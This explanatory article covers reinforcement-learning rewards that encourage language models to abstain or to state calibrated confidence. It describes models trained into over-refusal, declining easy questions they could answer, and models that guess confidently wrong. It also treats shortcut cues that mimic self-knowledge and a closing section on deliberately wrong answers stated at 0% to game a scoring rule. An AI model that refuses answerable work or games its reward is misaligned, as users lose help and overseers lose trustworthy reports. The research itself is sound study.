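# Reinforcement learning that rewards accurate self-assessment, and whether it teaches language models to monitor themselves

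## How a training reward can favour accurate self-assessment

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by giving each attempt a score, or reward, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it late in building large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model first learns to continue text from a very large body of human writing. Reinforcement learning then makes it more likely to produce responses that earn reward, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem or a program that passes its tests.

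In most training of this kind, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Some research groups have instead tried rewards that a model can maximise only if its behaviour reflects its knowledge and abilities. They reward a model for declining questions it would get wrong, score the confidence it states, or reduce the reward when it looks things up. It is still unclear whether a model learns to monitor itself from this training or finds an easier way to get the same reward.

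### How the training works

Training is outcome-based when the score depends only on the result of a response, not on the steps that led to it. Much of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced.

One step of GRPO goes as follows. The training program gives the model a question and collects several responses. They differ, because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. A checker gives every response a reward. The program then works out each response's advantage:

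advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The program makes the tokens of that response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It also caps how much one update can change the model and penalizes the model for drifting far from a reference copy.

An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt, so a response's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with the others', as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses to each of about 144,000 questions, and its 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on a test of competition mathematics. Its rewards came from another trained model,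 while those for DeepSeek-R1-Zero came from fixed rules, such as checking whether the answer matched the correct one or running the code, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

*VeriGate* (2026) points to two properties of GRPO that matter for self-assessment. First, if all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Second, every step of a response gets the same credit. If a model writes "I remember this clearly" before giving a right answer, training reinforces that sentence along with the rest, whether or not it was true or helped.

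### Why guessing pays

A correctness-only reward gives 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, guessing earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 on average, while abstaining (declining to answer) earns 0. More generally, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average. Guessing is therefore never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever the model has any chance of being right.

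In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a language model that guesses to a student taking an exam that gives no marks for blanks. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Nine of the ten popular language-model tests they examined grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Their argument also applies to models that can search the web, because such a model still scores best by guessing when the search finds nothing useful. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) criticises the rewards used to train search agents for the same reason.

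Under GRPO, this arithmetic pushes the model towards guessing. In a group of eight responses where one is right by luck, five are wrong and two abstain, the average reward is 0.125. The lucky guess gets an advantage of about +2.65, while the wrong answers and the abstentions all get −0.38. If none of the eight is right, all the advantages are zero, which is the highest advantage an abstention can get under this reward.

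Kalai and colleagues mostly discuss tests rather than training. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence about training in *TruthRL*. They trained two models using GRPO and a two-valued reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for everything else. (GRPO's rescaling gives the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.) On CRAG, a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B initially got 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong without documents to consult, and abstained on about 21%. After training, it got 35.3% right and 64.5% wrong. It almost never abstained, and it gave wrong answers to most of the questions it used to decline. Llama-3.1-8B changed in the same way, from about 15% abstentions to none.

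### Three degrees of pressure

A designer who wants accurate self-assessment can tie the reward to it more or less tightly.

The most direct way to reward accurate self-assessment is to score it. The model writes out its probability of being right (its stated confidence), and the reward depends on how close that number is to the outcome. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracted the Brier score, which is the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome. A wrong answer loses 0.81 if the stated confidence was 90%, but only 0.01 if it was 10%. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its honest probability.

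A reward can also encourage accurate self-assessment less directly, by making abstention better than a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues' main reward gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering then earns 2*p* − 1 on average, as *TIAR* (2026) spells out, so it beats abstaining only when *p* is above 0.5, the answering threshold. The model never has to report a probability; it only has to answer when *p* is above the threshold and abstain when *p* is below it. In the group of eight above, the lucky guess now gets +2.12, the abstentions +0.71 and the wrong answers −0.71.

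Training with GRPO can make a model abstain more often than the reward was designed to encourage. *EchoSpec* (2026), a paper on search agents, proves that when a group of responses contains only abstentions and errors, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty for errors. With two abstentions and six errors, the abstentions get +1.73 and the errors −0.58 whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or a tenth of a point. With the smaller penalty, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above about 9%, but in the experiment it was abstaining on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps. Subtracting the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation preserves the effect of the penalty's size.

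The least direct way to reward accurate self-assessment is to base the reward only on success and the resources used. Suppose a right answer adds 1 to the reward, a search subtracts 0.2, and searching brings the model's chance of success to 95% on any question. The expected reward from searching is then 0.75. The model should therefore answer straight away if its closed-book accuracy (how often it is right without tools or help) on a question is 90%, and search if it is 30%. A model that can tell these two questions apart will get a higher average reward than one that can't, even though the reward doesn't measure confidence.

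A model rewarded for the accuracy of its stated confidence could learn to report accurate confidence without using it for anything else. If the reward depends only on task success and a penalty for searching, the model doesn't have to report on itself, so any self-knowledge it develops is there because it helped with the task. This setting also leaves the most room for shortcuts, because the model may earn nearly as much by searching on the kinds of question where searching usually helps as by judging whether it knows the answer to each one.

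### Calibration and discrimination

Good self-assessment has two parts, calibration and discrimination, and a model can have either without the other. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. A perfect ECE is 0. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

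The table compares three imaginary models on the same ten questions. Each would get six right and four wrong if it answered all of them. The last column shows what each would earn under the +1, 0, −1 reward if it answered only when its confidence was above 50%.

| Model | Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| B | 95% on the six right, 85% on the four wrong | 0.37 | 1.00 | 2 |
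| C | 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 | 3 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Model B is badly calibrated, since it is 85% sure of answers that are all wrong, but a cutoff of 90% would perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A reward for abstention could move model B's cutoff to 90%, and it would then score six points with its confidence levels still wrong. A reward on stated confidence would have to correct those levels. Under a correctness-only reward, all three models answer everything and score six points each, so the reward doesn't reflect the differences between them.

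ECE and AUROC also disagree in real measurements. Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and compared ways of measuring its confidence. A simple linear classifier on the model's internal activations had a fairly low ECE of 0.10 but an AUROC of 0.55, barely above chance. The probability the model assigned to the words of its answer had a poor ECE of 0.36 but a better AUROC of 0.72. The model and its answers were the same in both cases, so a single score for self-knowledge would have hidden the difference.

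Results can also change with the questions. Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash twelve factual questions. The model gave 100% confidence on eleven and 95% on the other, but eight of its answers were marked correct. One of the four marked wrong was a correct list of Nobel laureates that included a middle initial missing from the answer key. On a separate set of 24 questions, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.55 with its accuracy. This was a small exploratory study, but it is a reason to be wary of inferring a general ability, or a general lack of one, from a single test.

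### What a rewarded model might have learned

Language models produce sentences about inner states before this training begins. Human writing is full of people saying they are unsure, or that a name is on the tip of their tongue, and a model trained to continue such text learns where those sentences usually appear. It may not need to have the states those sentences describe. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) report the view that apparent self-reflection in language models is a by-product of copying patterns in the training data.

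Outcome rewards, unlike imitation, penalise a model for false self-assessments rather than for unusual wording. A model that answers when it should have abstained loses reward, however naturally it hedges. Such training might therefore build an ability that imitation does not. But the reward depends only on behaviour, so any internal process that produces the same behaviour on the training questions receives the same reward.

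Self-monitoring means an internal process that registers the model's own current state and that the model uses in its decisions or reports. An internal signal that predicts the model's errors is not self-monitoring if it has no effect on what the model does. Researchers use the term more loosely. Liu and colleagues found no agreed definition of metacognition for language models, and Oliveira separates a strict sense, in which stated confidence matches the system's own internal degree of belief, from a behavioural sense, in which it matches the facts. Calibration and discrimination measure only the behavioural sense. Privileged access is the further claim that the model has information about itself that an outside observer of the same question and behaviour would lack.

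There are at least three things a model might have learned from being rewarded for accurate self-assessment.

A model that assesses itself accurately might have learned cues in the question. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, separate information about the question from information about the model. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a rule that lowers confidence on history questions will look like self-knowledge. So will a rule that raises confidence on yes-or-no questions, where a blind guess is right half the time. On one set of factual questions, they found that Llama-3-8B mostly succeeded on some subjects and mostly failed on others, so the subject alone is a strong clue to whether it will succeed. They also criticise a well-known test of self-knowledge that includes questions such as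 "Do you like to go to the mountains?" The test labels that question unanswerable whatever the model knows, so a model can pass through reading comprehension alone.

If a model assesses itself using only cues to a question's difficulty, its self-assessment should get worse on new subjects and question formats, where the old cues no longer indicate difficulty. The model should also fail to distinguish between two questions of the same type and apparent difficulty when it knows the answer to only one. An outside observer who had studied the model's record could predict its errors as well as the model could.

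The model might instead have learned to use the spread of its possible answers, reporting higher confidence when it would give the same answer nearly every time and lower confidence when its answers would vary. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) measures this consistency on multiple-choice questions. It divides the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options by the largest possible entropy, then subtracts the result from 1. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0. One that gives a single option 97% and each of the others 1% scores about 0.88, even if the favoured option is wrong.

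The spread of a model's possible answers should remain a useful signal on new subjects, since every question produces some spread. It should fail on mistakes the model makes consistently. Using it could count as self-monitoring, because the spread is a fact about the model's own state. But it would be weak evidence of privileged access, since anyone could measure much the same thing by asking the model the same question fifty times.

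The third possibility is *a richer representation of what the model knows*, which tracks whether the model has good grounds for an answer as well as how settled the answer is. Such a model should do well on new subjects and show low confidence on at least some of the errors it makes every time. Learning a new fact through further training should raise its confidence on the related question, without more practice at judging confidence. If two models have different knowledge, the one that knows the answer to a question should be more confident, even when the wording gives no hint.

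Yax and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this can go very far. A model has no direct access to the truth and learns from text that contains falsehoods, so its internal signal may be the same for a false belief as for a true one. Some confident errors may therefore be impossible to detect from internal signals alone. This would limit any kind of self-monitoring, but the three explanations would still predict different results for unfamiliar subjects and for questions that look alike. More than one explanation may also apply to the same model, in proportions that vary with the material.

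## Rewarding a model for saying it does not know

Kalai and colleagues argue that some false statements are unavoidable after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue text. They prove that even a model trained on error-free text would produce some, because generating only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Nothing else about a person predicts their birthday, for example, so a model that has seen the date only once may not have learned it. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

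Later training could teach the model to decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues think it mostly fails to do so because developers tune models to do well on tests that reward guessing. They doubt that adding a few tests that check for invented facts would change this, so they want the best-known tests to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Some human exams have worked this way, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

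### Where the answering threshold falls

In their scheme the question names a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right can therefore expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. This is positive exactly when *p* is above *t*, so the threshold in the question is also the answering threshold. At *t* = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with an 80% chance of being right expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points from answering, and one with a 70% chance expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. At *t* = 0.5 it is 1 point, which gives the +1, 0, −1 reward that Wei and colleagues used in *TruthRL*.

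A designer can also leave the penalty at 1 and change *a*, the reward for abstaining. Answering is then better when 2*p* − 1 is more than *a*, which means when *p* is above (1 + *a*)/2. Setting *a* to −0.5 lowers the threshold to 0.25, and setting it to 0.5 raises the threshold to 0.75.

This arithmetic assumes that the model can tell which questions it is more likely to answer correctly. A model with the same estimate of *p* for every question does best by answering all of them or none of them.

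### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on questions from CRAG, and had a larger language model judge the answers. They then tested both models on CRAG and on three other sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents.

With documents, Llama's wrong answers on CRAG fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. It abstained on the remaining 24%. The version trained with the two-valued reward got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong, so the three-valued reward halved the errors but lowered accuracy by about four points. Qwen without documents lost more accuracy, with right answers falling from 30.6% to 24.9%. Its wrong answers fell from 48.1% to 8.7%, and it declined about two-thirds of the questions.

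Wei and colleagues rank methods by "truthfulness", the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The training reward is equivalent to this measure, so the method trained on it unsurprisingly came first. The separate percentages of right and wrong answers are more informative.

They also varied the reward for abstaining. Llama abstained on 15.4% of CRAG questions when the reward was −0.5 points, 24.0% when it was 0 and 33.7% when it was 0.5. The thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 predict an increase in this direction.

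Wei and colleagues conclude that the model had learned where its knowledge ends. One piece of evidence comes from a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly. The trained model abstained on 84.5% of them and got the rest wrong. This is weak support, because these questions may well share features visible in their wording, and the model could have abstained based on those features rather than on what it knew.

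A comparison with imitation training is more persuasive. The researchers used an imitation method called R-Tuning, sampling 256 answers to each training question and teaching the model to write "I don't know" wherever all 256 were wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model got 83.0% right, but the R-Tuning model declined to answer 91.3%. The model trained with the three-valued reward declined only 2.7% and got 84.6% right. Unlike reinforcement learning, imitation had taught the model to decline many problems it could solve. Even so, a model following a rule such as "decline questions about obscure facts" would also have passed this test, because school mathematics looks nothing like trivia.

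### Turning the abstention reward up and down

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the abstention reward more widely on two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. They used four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

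| Reward for abstaining | Answering threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained (%) | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Qwen became more selective as the threshold rose. Before training it was right on 71% of the questions it chose to answer, and with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining it was right on 82%. Granite went from never abstaining to always abstaining, which the thresholds alone can't explain. With a reward of 0 it answered 21 questions in 100 and got 15 of them right, or 71%. That is above the threshold of 0.65 for a reward of 0.3, so it should have kept answering those questions when abstaining earned 0.3. Answering them and abstaining on the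 rest would have earned about 0.32 per question, only slightly more than the 0.30 it earned by always abstaining.

On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite had the opposite difficulty. Before training it abstained on only 0.03% of them, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model sometimes produces. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it got 66% right, got 34% wrong and never abstained. Jha and colleagues therefore tried first teaching it, by imitation, to decline problems it had got wrong. After they then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 for abstaining, the model declined 96.1% of the problems and got 1.9% right and 2.0% wrong. Its average reward was about zero, whereas the model that never abstained would have averaged 0.32 under the same reward. The training therefore did poorly even on the reward it was meant to maximise.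 Jha and colleagues blame the imitation stage, which left the model answering "I don't know" about 60% of the time, and from which it didn't recover.

### How training collapses into constant abstention

GRPO can produce this kind of failure without an imitation stage. Suppose the model gives eight responses to one question, and five are wrong and three abstain. Under the +1, 0, −1 reward, the average is −5/8 = −0.625, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. The advantages are:

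- each abstention: (0 + 0.625) ÷ 0.484 ≈ +1.29
- each wrong answer: (−1 + 0.625) ÷ 0.484 ≈ −0.77

The update makes "I don't know" more likely and the five wrong answers less likely, which is the right change for this question. In general, abstentions get a positive advantage when a group has more wrong answers than right ones, and a negative advantage when it has more right ones.

Making "I don't know" more likely on hard questions can do harm by making it more likely on easy ones too. A right answer to one question is useless for the next, but the same network can produce "I don't know" for every question. As the model abstains more, fewer groups of responses contain a right answer that could counteract this. Suppose the model now answers a question only 1% of the time, and 90% of those answers are right. About 93% of its groups of eight responses will then contain no right answer. When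 the model abstains in all eight, it learns nothing from the question.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "abstention trap". They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Among the groups that affect abstention, the most common type contained only errors and abstentions. With a batch size of 64, the smallest they tried, Llama soon abstained on every question and stopped learning.

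Their fix varies the reward for abstaining from group to group. If at least one response in the group is right, they treat the question as one the model can answer. Right answers then get a reward of +1, while errors and abstentions both get −1. If no response is right, abstentions get +1 and errors get −1. The model's own samples therefore update the estimate of what it knows during training.

This reward alone doesn't remove the trap, because a model that abstained on everything would never produce a right answer and so would earn +1 every time. Gao and colleagues therefore begin with a stage that rewards only correctness on half of the questions. On those questions, if a group of responses contains only errors and abstentions, they all receive the same reward and the group has no effect. The second stage uses the new reward on every question. The first-stage mixture matters because when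 they used the correctness-only reward for that whole stage, the model stopped abstaining and the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

On Natural Questions, Llama originally answered 38.7% of questions right and 55.3% wrong. Training with the fixed three-valued reward changed this to 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong, and training with KARL changed it to 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong. For Qwen, the fixed reward gave 11.9% right and 5.1% wrong, while KARL gave 26.3% right and 24.2% wrong. Whether KARL improves on the fixed reward depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If each wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, KARL scores higher on Llama (26.0 points per hundred questions against 23.4) and lower on Qwen (2.1 against 6.8).

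KARL's reward may explain its higher error rate. The reward penalizes abstention if even one of eight responses is correct. If the other seven responses all attempt an answer, answering has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is above about 0.2. KARL avoids excessive abstention partly by encouraging the model to be less cautious, so its results don't show that the model became better at telling what it knows.

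### Why the usual safeguard fails

GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference copy may not stop the collapse, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Suppose the model answers with probability *a*. Training adjusts an underlying number that determines *a*, and a small adjustment changes *a* in proportion to *a*(1 − *a*). That product is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers one time in ten thousand. The reward's effect on the underlying number and the penalty's effect both contain this factor, so both shrink towards zero as the model stops answering. A penalty that measured the drift in the opposite direction would grow without limit and keep the model answering some of the time, but it isn't the standard one.

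They prove that the collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering everything must lose points on average.
- The questions must share a limited signal of confidence, so that a push on hard questions also moves easy ones.
- Abstention must be an action the model chooses during training.

While the model collapses, its average reward rises from below zero towards zero. Someone watching the training curve would see steady improvement.

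Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. They made the first token of each response a choice between answering and refusing, so they could directly measure the probability of answering. They also used a training method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, to rule out that step as the cause. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates in all three runs. When forced to answer those questions, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the probability of answering the easy ones stayed at 1.000, so the reward signal from the hard questions had caused the model to refuse easy questions it could answer correctly.

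A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates. The model answered almost no questions for about 6,000 more updates, then recovered. The collapse therefore isn't always permanent, but few developers would continue training for that long.

Che and colleagues suggest that *TruthRL* worked because answering its training questions didn't lose reward on average, and figures from the other studies fit this. The table lists models trained with GRPO and the +1, 0, −1 reward, ordered by how far right answers exceeded wrong ones at the start of training.

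| Model, questions and source | Before: right / wrong (%) | After: right / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, medical exams (Jha and colleagues) | 65.4 / 27.3 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG with documents (Wei and colleagues) | 49.0 / 38.4 | 50.4 / 17.3 / 32.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG with documents (Wei and colleagues) | 48.8 / 43.5 | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 |
| Granite-3.3-2B, medical exams (Jha and colleagues) | 44.8 / 48.6 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
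| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions (Gao and colleagues) | 38.7 / 55.3 | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions (Gao and colleagues) | 23.0 / 44.5 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |

The three models that started with more right answers than wrong ones abstained on a third of the questions or fewer after training, while the other three abstained on more than half. Some of this difference is appropriate, because a model that can answer fewer questions correctly should abstain more. But Granite also lost two-thirds of its right answers, and Qwen2.5-7B lost nearly half of its right answers on Natural Questions. This suggests that the reward made both models less likely to answer in general, in addition to whatever it taught them about individual questions.

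Dividing by the standard deviation causes a further distortion once a model abstains almost every time. If one response in a group of eight answers and seven abstain, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, however large the penalty. A penalty of 4.5 is meant to teach the model to answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.82, but in these groups it learns to answer whenever that chance is above 0.5.

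Che and colleagues recommend taking the choice to abstain out of training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence, and the system that deploys it withholds answers whose confidence is too low. In their three runs of this method on small models, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose too. The confidence came from a simple classifier reading the model's internal activations, so they haven't shown that the method works when the model writes out its confidence itself.

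### Thresholds stated in the prompt

With a fixed penalty, it is also unclear what a successful model has learned, because a model can earn most of the reward at any one threshold by learning which kinds of question to decline. Kalai and colleagues proposed a stricter test, called behavioural calibration, in which the tester changes the threshold in the instructions and checks whether the model's answers and errors change to match.

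Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. It should answer if the prompt sets the confidence threshold at 0.3 and abstain if the threshold is 0.8. To do both, the model has to rank questions by how likely it is to be right, and the ranking has to correspond roughly to actual probabilities. Learning a fixed class of questions to decline is not enough. The threshold at which the model stops answering a question also gives an estimate of its confidence, so there is no need to ask for a number.

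ERT, an earlier attempt to train this behaviour, failed. The model abstained equally often whatever the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to GRPO and fixes it with a method called RLEC. In most groups the responses earn only one or two different rewards, so the size of the penalty cancels out, as it did in *EchoSpec*, and the model receives nearly the same training signal at every threshold. In a group of five errors and three abstentions, for example, each error gets −0.77 and each abstention gets +1.29 whether the prompt sets the threshold at 0.5 or 0.9.

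RLEC subtracts the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation. In the same group, an abstention then gets +0.625 at a threshold of 0.5 and +5.625 at 0.9. This restores the difference between thresholds, but the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, so a few prompts with high thresholds can dominate training. He and colleagues therefore multiply all three rewards by (1 − *t*) raised to a power *b*, which they increase steadily from 0 to 1 during training. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which decision is best. At *b* = 1, a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. (Adding these rewards up over all thresholds below a stated confidence and doubling the total gives the Brier-based reward that Damani and colleagues used.) With *b* fixed at 1, the model failed to distinguish the thresholds, and with *b* fixed at 0, its abstention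 rate swung sharply during training.

They trained models of 4 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 questions, half of them mathematics and half from HotpotQA, with a randomly chosen threshold in each prompt. Across eight tests, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions on which the smaller model abstained from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with ERT and the *TruthRL* reward barely changed. On problems from a mathematics competition, a model trained with RLEC responded to thresholds spaced 0.01 apart, and its wrong answers fell much faster than its right ones as the threshold rose. It also kept adjusting up to 0.95, although the thresholds used in training went no higher than 0.90.

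This is better evidence of graded self-assessment than a high abstention rate under one fixed reward. It doesn't show where the grading comes from, since the model could be relying on features of the question that also vary by degree, such as the length of a problem or the obscurity of a name.

Results on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, give a reason for doubt. The smaller model got under 5% right when it had to answer every question, so it should have declined nearly all of them at any threshold above 0.1. But its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer fell short of the threshold by an average of 38 percentage points, out of a possible 45. He and colleagues suggest that on such tests the model knows too little to have many right answers to separate from wrong ones. But a model that recognised its ignorance could have abstained. Constant abstention scores 0 on their measure, which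 averages the *b* = 1 reward over ten thresholds, while the smaller model scored −0.107 and the larger one −0.132. Both models had learned to follow a threshold on material like their training questions but did much worse on unfamiliar facts, as one would expect if they relied partly on cues to difficulty.

### Models trained only to be right

Training that rewards only correctness can make a model less likely to abstain, both on questions it can't answer and on questions that have no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions. Many of the questions lacked necessary information, such as one that asks for a dog's dose of a drug prescribed per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. Others rested on false premises or had no known answer. Two models trained for extended reasoning declined such questions 24% less often on average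 than the models they were built from. They did worse even on mathematics, where they sometimes invented the missing information.

Those two models had learned from examples of written reasoning, so their results don't isolate the effect of a correctness reward. The Tülu 3 models isolate it better, because their developers released a copy after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention mostly improved through the stages based on examples and human preferences, then got worse after the final stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

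Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used PPO to train four models on competition mathematics with a correctness-only reward. They then tested the models on problems that another model had made unsolvable, for instance by deleting a necessary number. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. After training, Qwen2.5-7B gave that reply on 1% of the unsolvable problems.

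When Shi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training problems with unsolvable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those, the model declined 73% of unsolvable problems. It also declined 94% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, although it had trained only on mathematics. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 88%, compared with 90% after training that rewarded only correct answers. The smallest of the four models, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly improved at declining unsolvable mathematics problems.

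The repair takes little effort, but it teaches the model to notice defective problems rather than to know its own limits. Noticing a defect requires careful reading and reasoning about the problem. On solvable problems, "I don't know" still earned nothing, so the model had no reason to admit that a problem was too hard for it.

Models may recognise that a question is flawed and answer it anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found that their two models expressed uncertainty more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, which were often definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't. If so, training only for correctness may weaken models' tendency to decline questions they recognise as flawed more than it weakens their ability to recognise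 the flaws.

Evidence on the leading commercial models is thinner. Che and colleagues cite results from AA-Omniscience, a 2025 test of factual knowledge that subtracts a point for each error. At least 33 of the roughly three dozen models tested scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. In 2026, *TIAR* compared an 8-billion-parameter model trained to abstain with three commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which newer versions have since replaced. On questions with no known answer, the small model was more accurate than all three at identifying when to abstain, although it had far less factual knowledge. Those questions again test whether a model can recognise an unanswerable question, not whether it can predict which answerable ones it will get wrong.

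Several companies have published research on rewarding abstention. Three of the four researchers behind *Why Language Models Hallucinate* were affiliated with OpenAI, most of the *TruthRL* team worked at Meta, and RLEC came from ByteDance. The training experiments used openly available models, mostly small ones, so they don't show which rewards these companies use in their commercial products.

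## Scoring the confidence a model states

A reward for abstaining trains a single decision, whether to answer or decline. The alternative is to have the model answer every question and to score the confidence it states. Damani and colleagues call their version RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Its reward is correctness minus the Brier score:

reward = outcome − (stated confidence − outcome)²

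At a stated confidence of 80%, a right answer earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and a wrong answer earns −0.64.

### Why the honest number pays best

Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states a confidence of *q*. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² = 2*q* − *q*², and a wrong one earns −*q*². The expected reward is therefore

*p*(2*q* − *q*²) − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

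The term (*q* − *p*)² is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model maximizes its reward by reporting the true probability. Its average reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so answers more likely to be correct still get a higher reward. An answer with an 80% chance of being correct gets 0.64 on average, and one with a 40% chance gets 0.16.

Each answer is either right or wrong under a fixed answer key, so *p* must depend on what the model can work out. It is the share of right answers among those the model can't tell apart. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones does best by stating its overall accuracy every time.

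A model that can tell which questions it is more likely to get right can earn a higher reward. Of the three imaginary models in the earlier table, model A states 60% on everything and averages 0.36. Model C correctly states 80% on some questions and 40% on others, and averages 0.40. Model B ranks its answers perfectly but averages only 0.31 because it is far too sure of the wrong ones.

### Answering wrongly on purpose

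A model can also report its confidence accurately by writing a nonsense answer and stating 0%. Whether training encourages this depends on how the reward combines correctness with confidence.

The table compares four rewards. The log score, another proper scoring rule, gives ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one.

| Reward | Honest 30% answer | Honest 70% answer | Nonsense at 0% |
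|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the Brier score, nothing for correctness | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.31 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Correctness minus the Brier score (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0 |

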